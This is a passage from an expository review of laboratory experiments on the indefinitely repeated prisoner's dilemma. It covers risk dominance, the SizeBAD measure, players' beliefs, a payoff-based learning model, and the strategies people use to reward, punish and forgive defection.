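The loss is 35 points in both columns because a Grim player is exploited only once, however long the game lasts. The gain grows with δ. At δ = 1/2, a player risks 35 points to gain 5, so they must be 87.5 percent sure that the partner plays Grim. At δ = 3/4, they need to be only 35 percent sure.

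This may be why mutual cooperation was uncommon in Dal Bó's experiment at δ = 1/2, even though it was an equilibrium under the second table. At δ = 3/4, cooperation requires similar confidence under the two tables, 31 percent for the first and 35 percent for the second. The rates of mutual cooperation were also similar, but slightly higher under the second table, where the higher confidence requirement would predict a lower rate.

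### Cooperation levels in six treatments

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also derived the higher threshold, by showing that only one rule for choosing between equilibria satisfies a set of axioms they proposed. They then tested it in an experiment that varied the sucker's payoff, among other things. With g = 1 and δ = 3/4, for example, raising ℓ from 1 to 8 leaves the equilibrium threshold at 0.5 but raises the confidence a player needs from 33 to 80 percent. Cooperation did respond to the sucker's payoff, and almost nobody cooperated in their treatment with ℓ = 8. They report that their threshold had strong predictive power.

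Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, gave players much more practice. In 18 sessions at New York University, 266 students each played between 23 and 77 supergames, with a new randomly drawn partner every time. Each student played in one of six treatments, which combined a reward for mutual cooperation, R, of 32, 40 or 48 points with a δ of 1/2 or 3/4. The other payoffs were always T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12. The table lists the treatments in order of SizeBAD, with the percentage of students who cooperated in round 1.

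| Treatment | Equilibrium? | Risk dominant? | SizeBAD | First supergame | All supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 3/4, R = 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 57 | 85 |
| δ = 3/4, R = 40 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 37 | 61 |
| δ = 1/2, R = 48 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 57 | 39 |
| δ = 1/2, R = 40 | Yes | No | 0.72 | 54 | 19 |
| δ = 3/4, R = 32 | Yes | No | 0.81 | 34 | 26 |
| δ = 1/2, R = 32 | No | No | 1 | 34 | 10 |

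SizeBAD is a poor predictor of who will cooperate in the first supergame. Over all supergames, cooperation falls steeply from the first row to the fourth. After the fourth row the order is less regular, since the treatment with a SizeBAD of 0.81 had more cooperation than the one with 0.72.

The table also shows that cooperation depends on more than how far δ lies above the equilibrium threshold. With δ = 1/2 and R = 48, δ exceeds the threshold by 0.42, compared with only 0.35 when δ = 3/4 and R = 40. Yet players cooperated much more in the second case, where they needed less confidence in their partners.

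The pooled data show a similar pattern. In the first supergame, 54 percent of players cooperated in round 1 when cooperation was risk dominant and 36 percent when it was not. By the seventh supergame, the figures were 56 and 16 percent. When cooperation could be sustained in equilibrium but was not risk dominant, players cooperated about as rarely as in one-round games. Among games with SizeBAD below 1/2, cooperation was more common when SizeBAD was smaller.

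### Why risk dominance is not enough

Even when cooperation was risk dominant, more than 40 percent of players in the pooled data defected in round 1 of the seventh supergame. In one treatment with δ = 0.875, g = 1/2 and ℓ = 3.5, only about a third cooperated, although cooperating was the better choice for anyone who saw more than a 35 percent chance that their partner was playing Grim. This surprised Dal Bó and Fréchette, because in coordination games played once, people usually settle on an equilibrium that is both best for everyone and safer.

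One reason is that risk dominance assumes players see a 50 percent chance that their partner plays Grim, and they may not. A player who thinks that only a quarter of the others will cooperate should defect whenever SizeBAD is above 25 percent. In the 2011 experiment, players with δ = 1/2 and R = 48 needed to see at least a 38 percent chance of a Grim partner to justify cooperating, and they cooperated in 39 percent of first rounds across all supergames. If those who began by cooperating were mostly playing Grim or a similar strategy, cooperating and defecting paid about equally well, and meeting a few partners who defected could make defection look better.

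Dal Bó and Fréchette ran nine sessions in which cooperation was risk dominant. First-round cooperation rose from the first supergame to the last in six of them and fell in three. Only the most favourable treatment, with δ = 3/4 and R = 48, reached high cooperation in all three of its sessions. SizeBAD is therefore more useful than a yes-or-no test of risk dominance, because it measures how much players can doubt that their partner will cooperate before defecting becomes the better choice. It doesn't measure how much doubt they actually have.

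### Two strategies out of infinitely many

Both measures are limited because they consider only two strategies, Grim and Always Defect. Replacing Grim with Tit-for-Tat would give the same thresholds, because two Tit-for-Tat players earn the same as two Grim players, and a match against Always Defect gives both sides the same payoffs with either strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette also cite Blonski and Spagnolo's result that if any cooperative strategy risk-dominates Always Defect in a pairwise comparison, Grim does too. This makes Grim the natural strategy for measuring the risk of cooperating. But a player who might meet Grim, Tit-for-Tat, an unconditional cooperator and a defector in the same session faces a more complicated choice than either measure describes.

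The threshold could predict cooperation correctly even if doubt about the partner isn't what stops people from cooperating. Breitmoser's *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (2013) showed that when δ meets Blonski and colleagues' threshold, a different equilibrium also exists. In this equilibrium, which he calls Semi-Grim, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random after anything else. If people play this strategy, they might begin cooperating at the same δ for reasons other than those in the two-strategy calculation.

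Evidence also suggests that people do not treat the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt, even though it resembles one in theory. In *Equilibrium Selection in Similar Repeated Games*, Duffy and Fehr (2014) had randomly matched, anonymous players switch between a repeated stag hunt and a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Groups that had learned to play the stag hunt efficiently did not then play the prisoner's dilemma efficiently, though they could have.

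Blonski and colleagues measured how favourable a game is to cooperation by how far δ lies above the risk-dominance threshold, while Dal Bó and Fréchette used SizeBAD. SizeBAD is easier to interpret because it is the confidence a player needs to cooperate. But the two measures have a correlation of −0.92 in the pooled data for the seventh supergame, so researchers cannot tell from these data which predicts better. The measures were also developed partly to explain experiments like those in the pool, so a harder test would use a game with a new source of strategic uncertainty.

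### Adding more people to doubt

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) created such a game in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* by changing the number of players. In their version of the dilemma, N people choose at the same time. If all the others cooperate, a player earns $20 by cooperating and $20 + X by defecting. If any of the others defects, the player earns $11 − X by cooperating and $11 by defecting. So X is the immediate cost of cooperating, whatever the others do. After each round, players learn only whether all the others cooperated.

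Normalised, g and ℓ both equal X/9, and the SizeBAD formula simplifies. With δ = 3/4, a player should cooperate if the probability that all the others play Grim is at least

(1 − δ)/δ × X/9 = X/27.

The required probability that all the others play Grim is 1/3 for X = $9 and 1/27 for X = $1. If each of the others plays Grim independently with probability p, the probability that all of them do is p raised to the power N − 1. A player in a group of four with X = $1 therefore needs p³ ≥ 1/27, or p ≥ 1/3, which is the same confidence in each person that a player in a pair needs with X = $9. The lower cost exactly offsets the added risk of cooperating in a larger group. If players instead believed that the others would all act alike, group size should make no difference.

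The researchers recruited 252 students at the University of Pittsburgh for four treatments of 20 supergames each. The table shows cooperation in the last five supergames.

| Group size and cost | Confidence needed in each other player | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, $9 | 33% | 50% | 45% |
| 4 players, $1 | 33% | 79% | 41% |
| 4 players, $9 | 69% | 4% | 1% |
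| 10 players, $1 | 69% | 36% | 19% |

With the cost held at $9, increasing the group from two players to four almost eliminated cooperation. In later rounds, the two treatments that required 33 percent confidence had nearly equal cooperation rates, despite their different group sizes and costs. The rates were less similar in the treatments that required 69 percent confidence. Boczoń and colleagues attribute the near-zero cooperation in groups of four with the $9 cost to constant failure. All four members of a group cooperated in only one of 1,145 rounds.

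SizeBAD predicted who would cooperate in round 1 much less well than it predicted whether groups would keep cooperating. When cooperating required the same confidence in others, far more people tried it at a cost of $1 than at a cost of $9. Some of them may have been willing to give up a dollar out of kindness, and unconditional cooperation was in fact more common at the lower cost.

These differences did not come from fixed habits. In further sessions with the $9 cost, the researchers changed the group size after ten supergames. When groups shrank from four to two, first-round cooperation immediately rose from 18 to 60 percent. When groups grew from two to four, cooperation stayed high for a while, then fell to 17 percent by the end.

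Another treatment gives more direct evidence that players' doubt about each other prevents cooperation. In groups of four with the $9 cost, players could exchange free-form messages before each of the last ten supergames. First-round cooperation rose from almost zero to 99 percent, and cooperation in later rounds reached 81 percent. The messages let players tell each other what they intended to do without changing the payoffs or, therefore, SizeBAD. When δ was 1/2, cooperation was barely an equilibrium even for a player certain that the others would cooperate, and messages raised first-round cooperation to only 30 percent. Cooperation in later rounds was 4 percent. The researchers acknowledge that messages can also make people feel closer to each other, so better information may not explain the whole effect.

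In another treatment, with groups of four and the $9 cost, only two members had to cooperate for the whole group to succeed. This requirement is easier to meet, but it leaves open who will cooperate and who will free ride. Cooperating is worthwhile only if exactly one other member cooperates, because with none the effort fails and with two or more it isn't needed. At this cost, no belief about the others makes cooperation worthwhile, so SizeBAD is 1. In the last five supergames, these groups succeeded in 26 percent of rounds, compared with 36 percent for pairs in which both had to cooperate. This fits the prediction, but groups of four that needed everyone to cooperate never succeeded in those supergames, even though their SizeBAD was lower, at 0.69.

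### Partners known to play Grim

Telling players exactly what their partner will do removes doubt more directly. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, participants knew they were playing a computer that followed Grim. They had to pass a quiz on how it worked, and in every round the screen showed the computer's move before they chose their own. With T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15, the best policy is to cooperate in every round if δ is above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it is below. The loss ℓ no longer matters, because the computer always starts by cooperating.

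John Duffy, Ed Hopkins and Tatiana Kornienko first ran the experiment with 100 students at the University of California, Irvine. First-round cooperation rose from 10 percent at δ = 0.1 to 76 percent at δ = 0.7. Using the estimates from the pooled data, they calculated that cooperation between people playing each other with these payoffs would rise only from 46 to 56 percent over the same range of δ without experience, and from 16 to 63 percent after 25 supergames. They take the stronger response in their experiment as a sign that their design reduced strategic uncertainty.

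That can only be part of the explanation, because at δ = 0.1 a selfish player should defect whatever the partner's strategy, so removing doubt gives no new reason to defect. Cooperation may instead be low there because players had no human partner to be kind to. The results from the sample of 149 online workers also weaken the conclusion, because their cooperation rose from 26 to 74 percent, about the increase calculated for experienced people playing each other.

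Many participants made choices that cost them money even when they knew how their partner would play. In a later experiment with 101 new students and longer games, 22 percent defected in round 1 at δ = 0.85, although cooperating throughout would have earned them an expected 500 points and defecting could earn at most 290. Risk aversion does not seem to explain such choices, since a paid test of risk attitudes did not predict them. Participants also cooperated when games were likely to be short and defecting was best. At δ = 0.4, more than half of the original students and more than half of the online workers cooperated in round 1.

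Only 2 percent of the original students followed the best policy in every choice. Just over half of the group cooperated at least once after defecting, even though the computer would never cooperate again. They made this mistake less often with practice.

Another mistake became more common. Most students at least once began a supergame by cooperating and defected later. The researchers suspect they were trying to guess the last round and collect the temptation payoff just before the game ended. This can't be a good plan when the chance of another round is always the same. In games between two people, a sudden defection after a run of cooperation could look like a loss of trust when the player is actually guessing that the game is about to end. A player who expects others to make such guesses has reason to doubt even a partner who has cooperated so far.

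## How experience and beliefs move people towards or away from cooperation

Players in these experiments meet one stranger after another, and each supergame gives them new evidence about how others behave and which choices pay. In the pooled data, first-round cooperation fell sharply with experience where cooperation was not risk dominant and hardly changed on average where it was.

In *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder combined the repeated games from the pooled data with those from four later papers, for a total of 161 sessions and 2,612 people. They divided the games more finely, by Δ, which is δ minus the risk-dominance threshold. Over a session, first-round cooperation falls when Δ is negative, stays near 50 percent when Δ is between 0 and 0.15, and rises when Δ is above 0.15.

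### What a single supergame changes

Dal Bó and Fréchette used 45,991 first-round choices to estimate how one supergame affects cooperation in the next, holding the payoffs and δ constant. If the previous partner cooperated in round 1, a player is about 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 1 with the next partner, who is almost always someone else. A previous supergame of 15 rounds instead of five adds about six points. People who cooperated at the start of the session are also 29 points more likely to cooperate in the first round of later supergames.

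The effect of meeting a cooperative partner may partly reflect the session, because a player who has just met a cooperator is more likely to be in a group where cooperation is already common. The effect of a supergame's length is easier to isolate, because chance alone determines when a supergame ends.

This effect is also more puzzling, because a player who knows δ learns nothing about the length of the next supergame from the length of the last one. Most of the people Dal Bó asked gave the expected length exactly. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the effect comes either from the minority who misjudge the length or from people revising their view of what cooperation is worth.

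The second explanation is that people repeat what has paid well. Two players who cooperate for 15 rounds earn three times as much as two who cooperate for five, while exploiting a Grim partner pays only once. People who do this will therefore cooperate more after a long supergame, even if they judge the odds correctly and know that its length was luck. The effect can last beyond the next supergame. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder cite a finding by Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer that groups whose early supergames run longer than expected cooperate more later in the session.

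### What people believe about their partners

Two experiments asked players directly what they expected. The first, Gill and Rosokha's *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), had 394 students at Purdue University play 25 supergames, with δ = 3/4 and the three payoff tables from Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2011 experiment (R = 32, 40 or 48). Players chose one of ten strategies at the start of each supergame, and a computer carried it out. In the first and last supergames, they also estimated what share of the other players had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. They had practised only against themselves, so their first estimates show what people expect before they have played against anyone else.

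In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) instead let 302 people choose round by round. Some played games of exactly eight rounds, and others played games with δ = 7/8, which have the same expected length. In the games with δ = 7/8, SizeBAD, the confidence a player needs for cooperation to be worthwhile, was only about 19 percent. From the fifth supergame on, players stated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, after making their own choice but before seeing their partner's. The researchers introduced the question late so that it would not influence how people approached the game, and they found no sign that it changed behaviour.

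Average beliefs were fairly accurate in both experiments. In Gill and Rosokha's first supergame, people expected more cooperation when the reward for it (R) was higher, but their beliefs varied less across the three payoff tables than their behaviour did. At R = 32, 68 percent chose a strategy that defects in round 1, and players overestimated cooperation. At R = 48, 30 percent chose such a strategy, and average beliefs were close to accurate.

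In the games with δ = 7/8, Aoyagi and colleagues found that average beliefs over the first eight rounds were within two percentage points of actual cooperation. But players underestimated cooperation by 11 points in round 1, when they had to decide whether to try cooperating, and by about six points in round 2. From round 3 on, the average error was close to zero.

People also revised their beliefs quickly within a supergame. Those who cooperated in round 1 and met a defector lowered their estimate of the chance that their partner would cooperate in the next round by more than 40 percentage points on average. Beliefs also depended on whether the game could continue, not only on past play. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 8 above 95 percent if the game could go on and below 60 percent if they knew that round was the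 last.

Beliefs changed more slowly across supergames. Gill and Rosokha scored each strategy by how often it would cooperate against an even mix of all ten. Players whose first 24 partners had chosen strategies 10 points more cooperative on this scale expected about eight points more cooperation by the end. But players who began 10 points more optimistic than others were still about four points more optimistic in the last supergame, after accounting for the partners they had met. Beliefs became more accurate overall, and the excess optimism at R = 32 shrank.

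Although individuals learned, average cooperation stayed roughly level over the 25 supergames at all three values of R. In the 2011 experiment with the same payoffs and δ, cooperation had risen when the reward was high. Gill and Rosokha suggest that their players had already learned a lot in training, and that committing to a strategy kept them from experimenting during a supergame.

People can also draw different lessons from similar partners. Gill and Rosokha measured trust with a questionnaire before play began. Trust did not predict behaviour in the first supergame, but afterwards more trusting people cooperated slightly more, by about two points for each standard deviation of trust. Trusting people reacted more strongly to partners who were more cooperative than usual, while distrustful people reacted more strongly to partners who were less cooperative than usual.

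### Whether choices fit beliefs

Only a quarter of Gill and Rosokha's players chose the best strategy for their stated beliefs in the first supergame. But choosing among the ten strategies was hard, and half of the players came within about 3 percent of the best expected payoff. In Aoyagi and colleagues' games with δ = 7/8, players who thought their partner more likely than not to cooperate in round 1 cooperated 94 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who put the chance below half.

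Aoyagi and colleagues also used players' forecasts to infer what they believed about their partners' whole strategies. A player who sees a 60 percent chance that their partner will cooperate in round 1 must see a 40 percent chance that the partner's strategy opens with defection. Changes in the player's forecasts after particular moves help to separate strategies that open the same way. For example, if the player defects against a cooperating partner, a partner using Grim will retaliate, but an unconditional cooperator will not. The calculation assumes that players update their beliefs by the rules of probability. On this evidence, most players in the δ = 7/8 games used strategies that were close to the best for their beliefs, but those beliefs varied greatly between players.

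People who always defected were estimated to believe that everyone else did too. This estimate is based on only about 14 people. It is also hard to explain by learning, since about four in five players opened with cooperation. Differences in belief among players who cooperate are easier to explain. One may think that her partners would never forgive a defection, and another that they would overlook it. As long as everyone cooperates, neither sees evidence that she is wrong.

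Players' beliefs matched their choices but may not have caused them. In both experiments, players reported their beliefs after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made. People may also assume that others think as they do, and Aoyagi and colleagues found that players tended to overestimate how many others used their own strategy. That assumption can't be the whole explanation, because 60 percent of Gill and Rosokha's players thought that no more than a fifth of the others had made the same choice as they had.

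### A model that learns from payoffs

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict cooperation without using beliefs at all. In their model, players become more likely to repeat an opening move that earned them a lot, a principle also behind Q-learning programs. The model works as follows:

1. In the first supergame, every player cooperates in round 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βΔ))). The estimates are α = −0.268 and β = 1.291, so the probability is 43 percent when Δ = 0 and 53 percent when Δ = 0.3.
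2. Each player has an experience score, e, which starts at zero. After a supergame, the player multiplies the total normalised payoff by λ = 0.182. She adds the result to e if she opened with cooperation and subtracts it if she opened with defection.
3. In the next supergame, she cooperates in round 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(α + βΔ + e))). Steps 2 and 3 then repeat.
4. After round 1, behaviour depends only on the previous round and never changes with experience. Players cooperate with probability 99.5 percent after mutual cooperation, 35.5 percent after only one of them cooperated and 1.2 percent after mutual defection. This is a version of Breitmoser's Semi-Grim.

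Suppose g = ℓ = 2 and δ = 0.8, so Δ = 0, and the first supergame lasts five rounds. The first two rows below are Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's examples, and the other two follow from the same formula.

| What happened in the first supergame | Player's payoff | Chance of opening with cooperation next time |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated throughout | 5 | 66% |
| Player defected on a cooperator, then both defected | 3 | 31% |
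| Player cooperated with a defector, then both defected | −2 | 35% |
| Both defected throughout | 0 | 43% (unchanged) |

If the supergame had lasted ten rounds, the figure in the first row would be 83 percent and the others would not change. So the model reproduces the effect of supergame length without assuming that anyone misjudges the odds.

The researchers tested the model by fitting it to some sessions and predicting average cooperation in others. They gave the simulated players the payoffs, δ, and the number and lengths of the supergames, but no information about the real players' choices. In a harder test, they predicted cooperation in games whose Δ fell in a range they had left out when fitting the model. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

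| Method | New sessions | New range of Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for every session | 22.7 | 29.7 |
| Prediction from Δ alone | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Best general machine-learning method | 12.0 | 15.3 |
| Learning model | 11.7 | 13.3 |

The learning model is clearly better than Δ alone in both tests. Its lead over the best machine-learning method could be due to chance in the first test and narrowly misses statistical significance in the second. But the learning model has only six parameters, and it shows how the predicted behaviour comes about.

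Letting the simulated players learn how to play later rounds as well as round 1 did not improve the predictions, possibly because players gain little from the extra learning. In a simulation, learning how to play round 1 raised a player's average normalised payoff per session from 43.6 to 54.3, and learning how to play later rounds too raised it only to 55.4.

The model also suggests a different reason why measures of strategic uncertainty predict cooperation. Δ has little direct effect on the opening move, and by the last supergame, experience accounts for about 88 percent of the predicted variation between treatments. Δ matters mainly because it is closely related to which opening move earns more. When Δ was negative, people who opened with defection earned more than those who opened with cooperation in all but one of the real sessions. When Δ was slightly positive, the two moves earned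 about the same on average. People may therefore stop cooperating in risky games because cooperating has earned them less, without working out how confident they need to be that the other player will cooperate.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tested two other models. One, in which players update beliefs about how many others play Tit-for-Tat or Always Defect, had a typical error of 13.8 points. The other, in which players learn from payoffs which of three fixed strategies to use, had a typical error of 13.2 points. Both errors were larger than the main model's but close to each other. The tests therefore give stronger evidence for Semi-Grim play after round 1 than for learning from payoffs rather than through beliefs, and they do not show that beliefs are unimportant.

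### How chance can decide the outcome

When players learn from the people they happen to meet, groups playing the same game can end up with different levels of cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette point out that this is most likely when players' initial beliefs are close to SizeBAD.

Two groups play a game with δ = 0.7 and g = ℓ = 1, for which SizeBAD is 0.3/0.7, about 43 percent. Everyone plays either Grim or Always Defect, so a partner's first move reveals the strategy. Each player begins as if she had met four people, two of whom played Grim, and believes that the share of Grim players equals the share she has seen, counting those four. Players try both strategies during the first four supergames, then play Grim if their belief is above 43 percent and Always Defect if it is below.

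| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 2/4 = 50% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Grim partners each player meets in the first four supergames | 2 | 1 |
| Belief after four supergames | 4/8 = 50% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
| Strategy from then on | Grim | Always Defect |
| Belief after ten more supergames | 14/18 = 78% | 3/18 = 17% |

The groups differ only in one of each player's early partners. After that, everyone in group A meets only cooperators and everyone in group B meets only defectors, so each group's experience confirms its belief. Players in group B are right to defect, because cooperating alone would lose money.

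Real people don't all switch at the same point, so chance rarely divides groups so neatly. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder used their model to estimate how large the effect of chance might be. They simulated 10,000 supergames of the 2011 experiment's treatment with δ = 1/2 and R = 48, for which SizeBAD is 0.38 and Δ is 0.11.

| Simulated group | Range of cooperation in the middle 90% of groups |
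|---|---|
| 14 people | 0–79% |
| 100 people | 15–64% |
| 1,000 people | 24–60% |
| 1,000 people, every supergame of exactly the expected length | 44–49% |

In a larger group, luck in who meets whom tends to average out, but luck in the length of supergames does not, because everyone in a simulated group plays supergames of the same length. Chance matters less when a game strongly favours one outcome. For groups of 14, the range was 0 to 4 percent in the least favourable of the six treatments and 54 to 100 percent in the most favourable.

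These simulations go far beyond the evidence, since the median real session had only 21 supergames. The model also assumes that the effect of experience never fades, which gives early luck a lasting influence, although a version with fading memory predicted no better. Still, real sessions vary in a similar way. When Δ was between 0 and 0.15, average cooperation ranged from 15 to 70 percent across the middle 90 percent of sessions, compared with 3 to 26 percent when δ was too low to sustain cooperation. Some of this spread reflects differences between the games in each category.

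Researchers who run only two or three sessions of such a game could therefore mistake luck for an effect of the experiment's design. Groups also do not always settle into one equilibrium or the other. In simulations of the δ = 1/2, R = 48 treatment, the median group was still cooperating 40 percent of the time after 10,000 supergames. Players who follow the same learning rule can develop opposite habits because their early partners differed, so some may keep defecting even in a game where most others have learned to cooperate.

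## The strategies people use to reward and punish

Cooperation rates do not show how players keep each other cooperating. Two people who cooperate in every round may be unconditional cooperators or Grim players, and, as Dal Bó and Fréchette point out, an observer never sees how they would react to a defection. The theory relies on the threat of punishment, so if people cooperated more at a high δ but never punished defection, the theory would be right about their cooperation but wrong about the reason for it.

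Counting how often players cooperate after each outcome of the previous round misses strategies that depend on earlier rounds. It also doesn't account for the fact that the partner's last move may be a response to what the player did earlier. *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* describes an experiment in which people saw records of play and built strategies to fit them. When several strategies fitted a record equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes.

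### Inferring strategies from choices

Dal Bó and Fréchette developed the most common method, strategy frequency estimation, for their 2011 experiment. It works as follows:

1. The researcher draws up a fixed list of strategies, such as Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim and Tit-for-Tat.
2. The method assumes that each player follows one strategy on the list throughout the supergames under study, usually the later ones in a session. In any round, the player may make a mistake with probability ε and choose the other move.
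3. For each player i and strategy s, count the choices that match the strategy, m, and those that don't, n. If the player were using s, the probability of all these choices would be Pᵢ(s) = (1 − ε)ᵐ εⁿ.
4. Let w(s) be the share of players who use strategy s. The researcher finds the shares and the error rate that make everyone's choices as likely as possible, by maximising

ln L = Σᵢ ln [Σₛ w(s) Pᵢ(s)].

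Suppose a player makes 16 choices in supergames where both sides always cooperate. Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Always Cooperate all fit these choices, so they can't show which strategy she uses. In one more supergame, her partner plays D C C C and she plays C D D D. Grim matches all four of these choices. Tit-for-Tat misses two, because it would have returned to cooperation in the third round, and Always Cooperate misses three. With an error rate of 5 percent, each miss makes her choices 19 times less likely under that strategy (0.95/0.05). Her choices are therefore 361 times as likely under Grim as under Tit-for-Tat, and 6,859 times as likely as under Always Cooperate.

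*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) tested the method on 60 simulated players with known strategies. It estimated the share of players using each strategy to within four percentage points. Real players are harder to classify because they make mistakes of their own and may not use any strategy on the method's list.

If the list of candidate strategies leaves out a common one, the analysis attributes its share of players to a similar strategy. Dal Bó and Fréchette's original list had six strategies. When Fudenberg and colleagues analysed the same data with a longer list, two of the added strategies accounted for more than half of the players in the treatment with δ = 3/4 and R = 40. About 35 percent seemed to use a harsher Tit-for-Tat that answers each defection with two rounds of punishment, and 22 percent used Tit-for-Two-Tats, which defects only after two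 defections in a row. The 35 percent estimate is rough, with a standard error of 13 percentage points.

### Asking players for their strategies

Researchers can also ask players to state a strategy and let a computer carry it out. This shows what a player would do in situations that never arise during play. But people may not normally think in complete plans, so being asked for one could change how they play, and they may struggle to describe what they do.

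Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to reduce these problems by introducing the plans gradually. Players first chose round by round, then specified a plan they could still override, and in the last stage the computer followed the plan for them. The table shows some of the results, for payoffs taken from the 2011 experiment.

| Treatment | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-Tat | Total |
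|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 32, δ = 1/2 | 53% | 6% | 5% | 64% |
| R = 32, δ = 3/4 | 47% | 10% | 10% | 67% |
| R = 32, δ = 9/10 | 14% | 17% | 39% | 70% |
| R = 48, δ = 1/2 | 25% | 36% | 19% | 80% |
| R = 48, δ = 3/4 | 12% | 35% | 30% | 77% |

With R = 32, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at δ = 0.72, but it is risk dominant only from δ = 0.82. The share of players choosing Always Defect fell only a little when δ passed 0.72, but fell by more than half when it passed 0.82. The players who gave it up mostly moved to strategies that punish. This supports the earlier evidence that people cooperate when cooperation is a good bet despite uncertainty about their partner. The pattern was not perfectly regular, since at δ = 0.95, 22 percent still chose Always Defect, and the three strategies together covered only 53 percent of players.

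Estimates from ordinary play are similar. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette compared 17 treatments from six experiments, including this one. In 15 of the treatments, most players used Always Defect, Grim or Tit-for-Tat. Some players used suspicious Tit-for-Tat, which defects first and then copies the partner. Unconditional cooperators were rare in nearly every treatment.

The split between Grim and Tit-for-Tat is less certain than their combined share. With R = 48 and δ = 3/4, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated from the 2011 choices that 55 percent played Tit-for-Tat, 20 percent played Grim and nobody played Always Defect. The elicitation experiment had different players, and more of them chose Grim than Tit-for-Tat. The two strategies differ only after someone has defected, which seldom happens when most people cooperate.

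Win-stay-lose-shift is nearly absent from all these results. It did very well in Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund's evolutionary simulations, and unlike Tit-for-Tat, it can form a subgame-perfect equilibrium when players are patient enough. Fudenberg and colleagues chose one of their payoff tables so that it would be an equilibrium, but found no sign that anyone used it there. They suspect that people find it unnatural to cooperate right after both sides have defected, as the strategy requires.

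### When a defection may be a mistake

A person who lets a partner down may have meant well. Fudenberg and colleagues created this uncertainty in an experiment by having a computer switch some of the players' moves. They recruited 384 people at Harvard and set δ at 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer switched each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when it had switched their own move, but they saw only the partner's final move, not the intended one. Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, so the ratio of benefit to cost, b/c, was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 4.

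Errors on this scale quickly ruin cooperation between Grim players. If both mean to cooperate, the chance that at least one of them defects by mistake in a given round is 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, or 23 percent. The first mistake comes after about four rounds on average, and both players then defect for good. If they instead waited for two consecutive rounds with a defection before doing so, cooperation would last about 22 rounds on average, well beyond the expected length of the game.

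Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not retaliate for the first defection, and forgiving if it returns to cooperation after punishing. Tit-for-Two-Tats is both. Tit-for-Tat is forgiving but not lenient, and a version of Grim that waits for two or three bad rounds before punishing is lenient but not forgiving. The table compares three error rates at b/c = 4, using each player's last four supergames.

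| Chance that a move is switched | None | 1/16 | 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Player cooperated just after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Player resumed cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 40% | 82% | 63% |

People were much more patient with a defector when the defection could have been an accident, and many said afterwards that this was why. In the treatment without errors, 24 percent of players cooperated unconditionally, and they made up most of the lenient players. With an error rate of 1/8, only 6 percent cooperated unconditionally, while 20 percent played Tit-for-Two-Tats. It is unclear why players were somewhat more lenient and forgiving at the lower of the two error rates.

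The strategies people used also depended on the gains from cooperation. At b/c = 1.5, where Always Defect is the only equilibrium, lenient strategies made up an estimated 18 percent of the total, compared with about 60 percent at all three higher ratios. Forgiving strategies became common more gradually, rising from 29 percent at b/c = 2 to 57 percent at b/c = 4.

Leniency also raised expected earnings. Fudenberg and colleagues calculated what each strategy would earn on average against the mix of strategies they had estimated. At b/c = 4, Tit-for-Two-Tats would earn 29.7 points per supergame, Tit-for-Tat 29.0, Grim 24.0 and Always Defect 21.0. In theory, a player can exploit Tit-for-Two-Tats by alternating between defection and cooperation, since the partner never sees two defections in a row, but hardly anyone tried this.

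At b/c = 4, 23 percent of players seemed to use Always Defect, which earned almost 30 percent less than the best strategy in use. Many of them had hardly ever tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that it earned more. Kindness does not seem to explain leniency, since players who gave more money to a stranger afterwards were no more likely to leave a first defection unpunished. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the experiment, by Colin Camerer and colleagues in 2016, and classifies it as successful.

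If players forgive a defection because it may be an accident, their behavior should depend on whether they can see what the partner meant to do. In a later experiment, published in 2015, Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber ran two treatments in which the computer again switched some moves, but players now saw both the partner's intended move and the actual one. Dal Bó and Fréchette report that Always Defect, Grim and Tit-for-Tat together accounted for 64 percent of players in one treatment and 28 percent in the other. They note that many more strategies are possible in this game, because a player can react to the intention, the result or both. The combined shares do not show how many players punished bad intentions and how many punished bad results.

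These experiments also expose a weakness in evolutionary models of cooperation, which often assume that players respond only to the previous round. With an error rate of 1/8, such models predict defection at b/c = 2 and b/c = 2.5, but players cooperated in 49 and 61 percent of rounds, partly because many used strategies that also depended on earlier rounds. Rossetti and Hilbe conclude from their review of human experiments that theory accurately describes the situations in which people cooperate, but that it is difficult to predict from theory which strategies they use in indefinitely repeated games.

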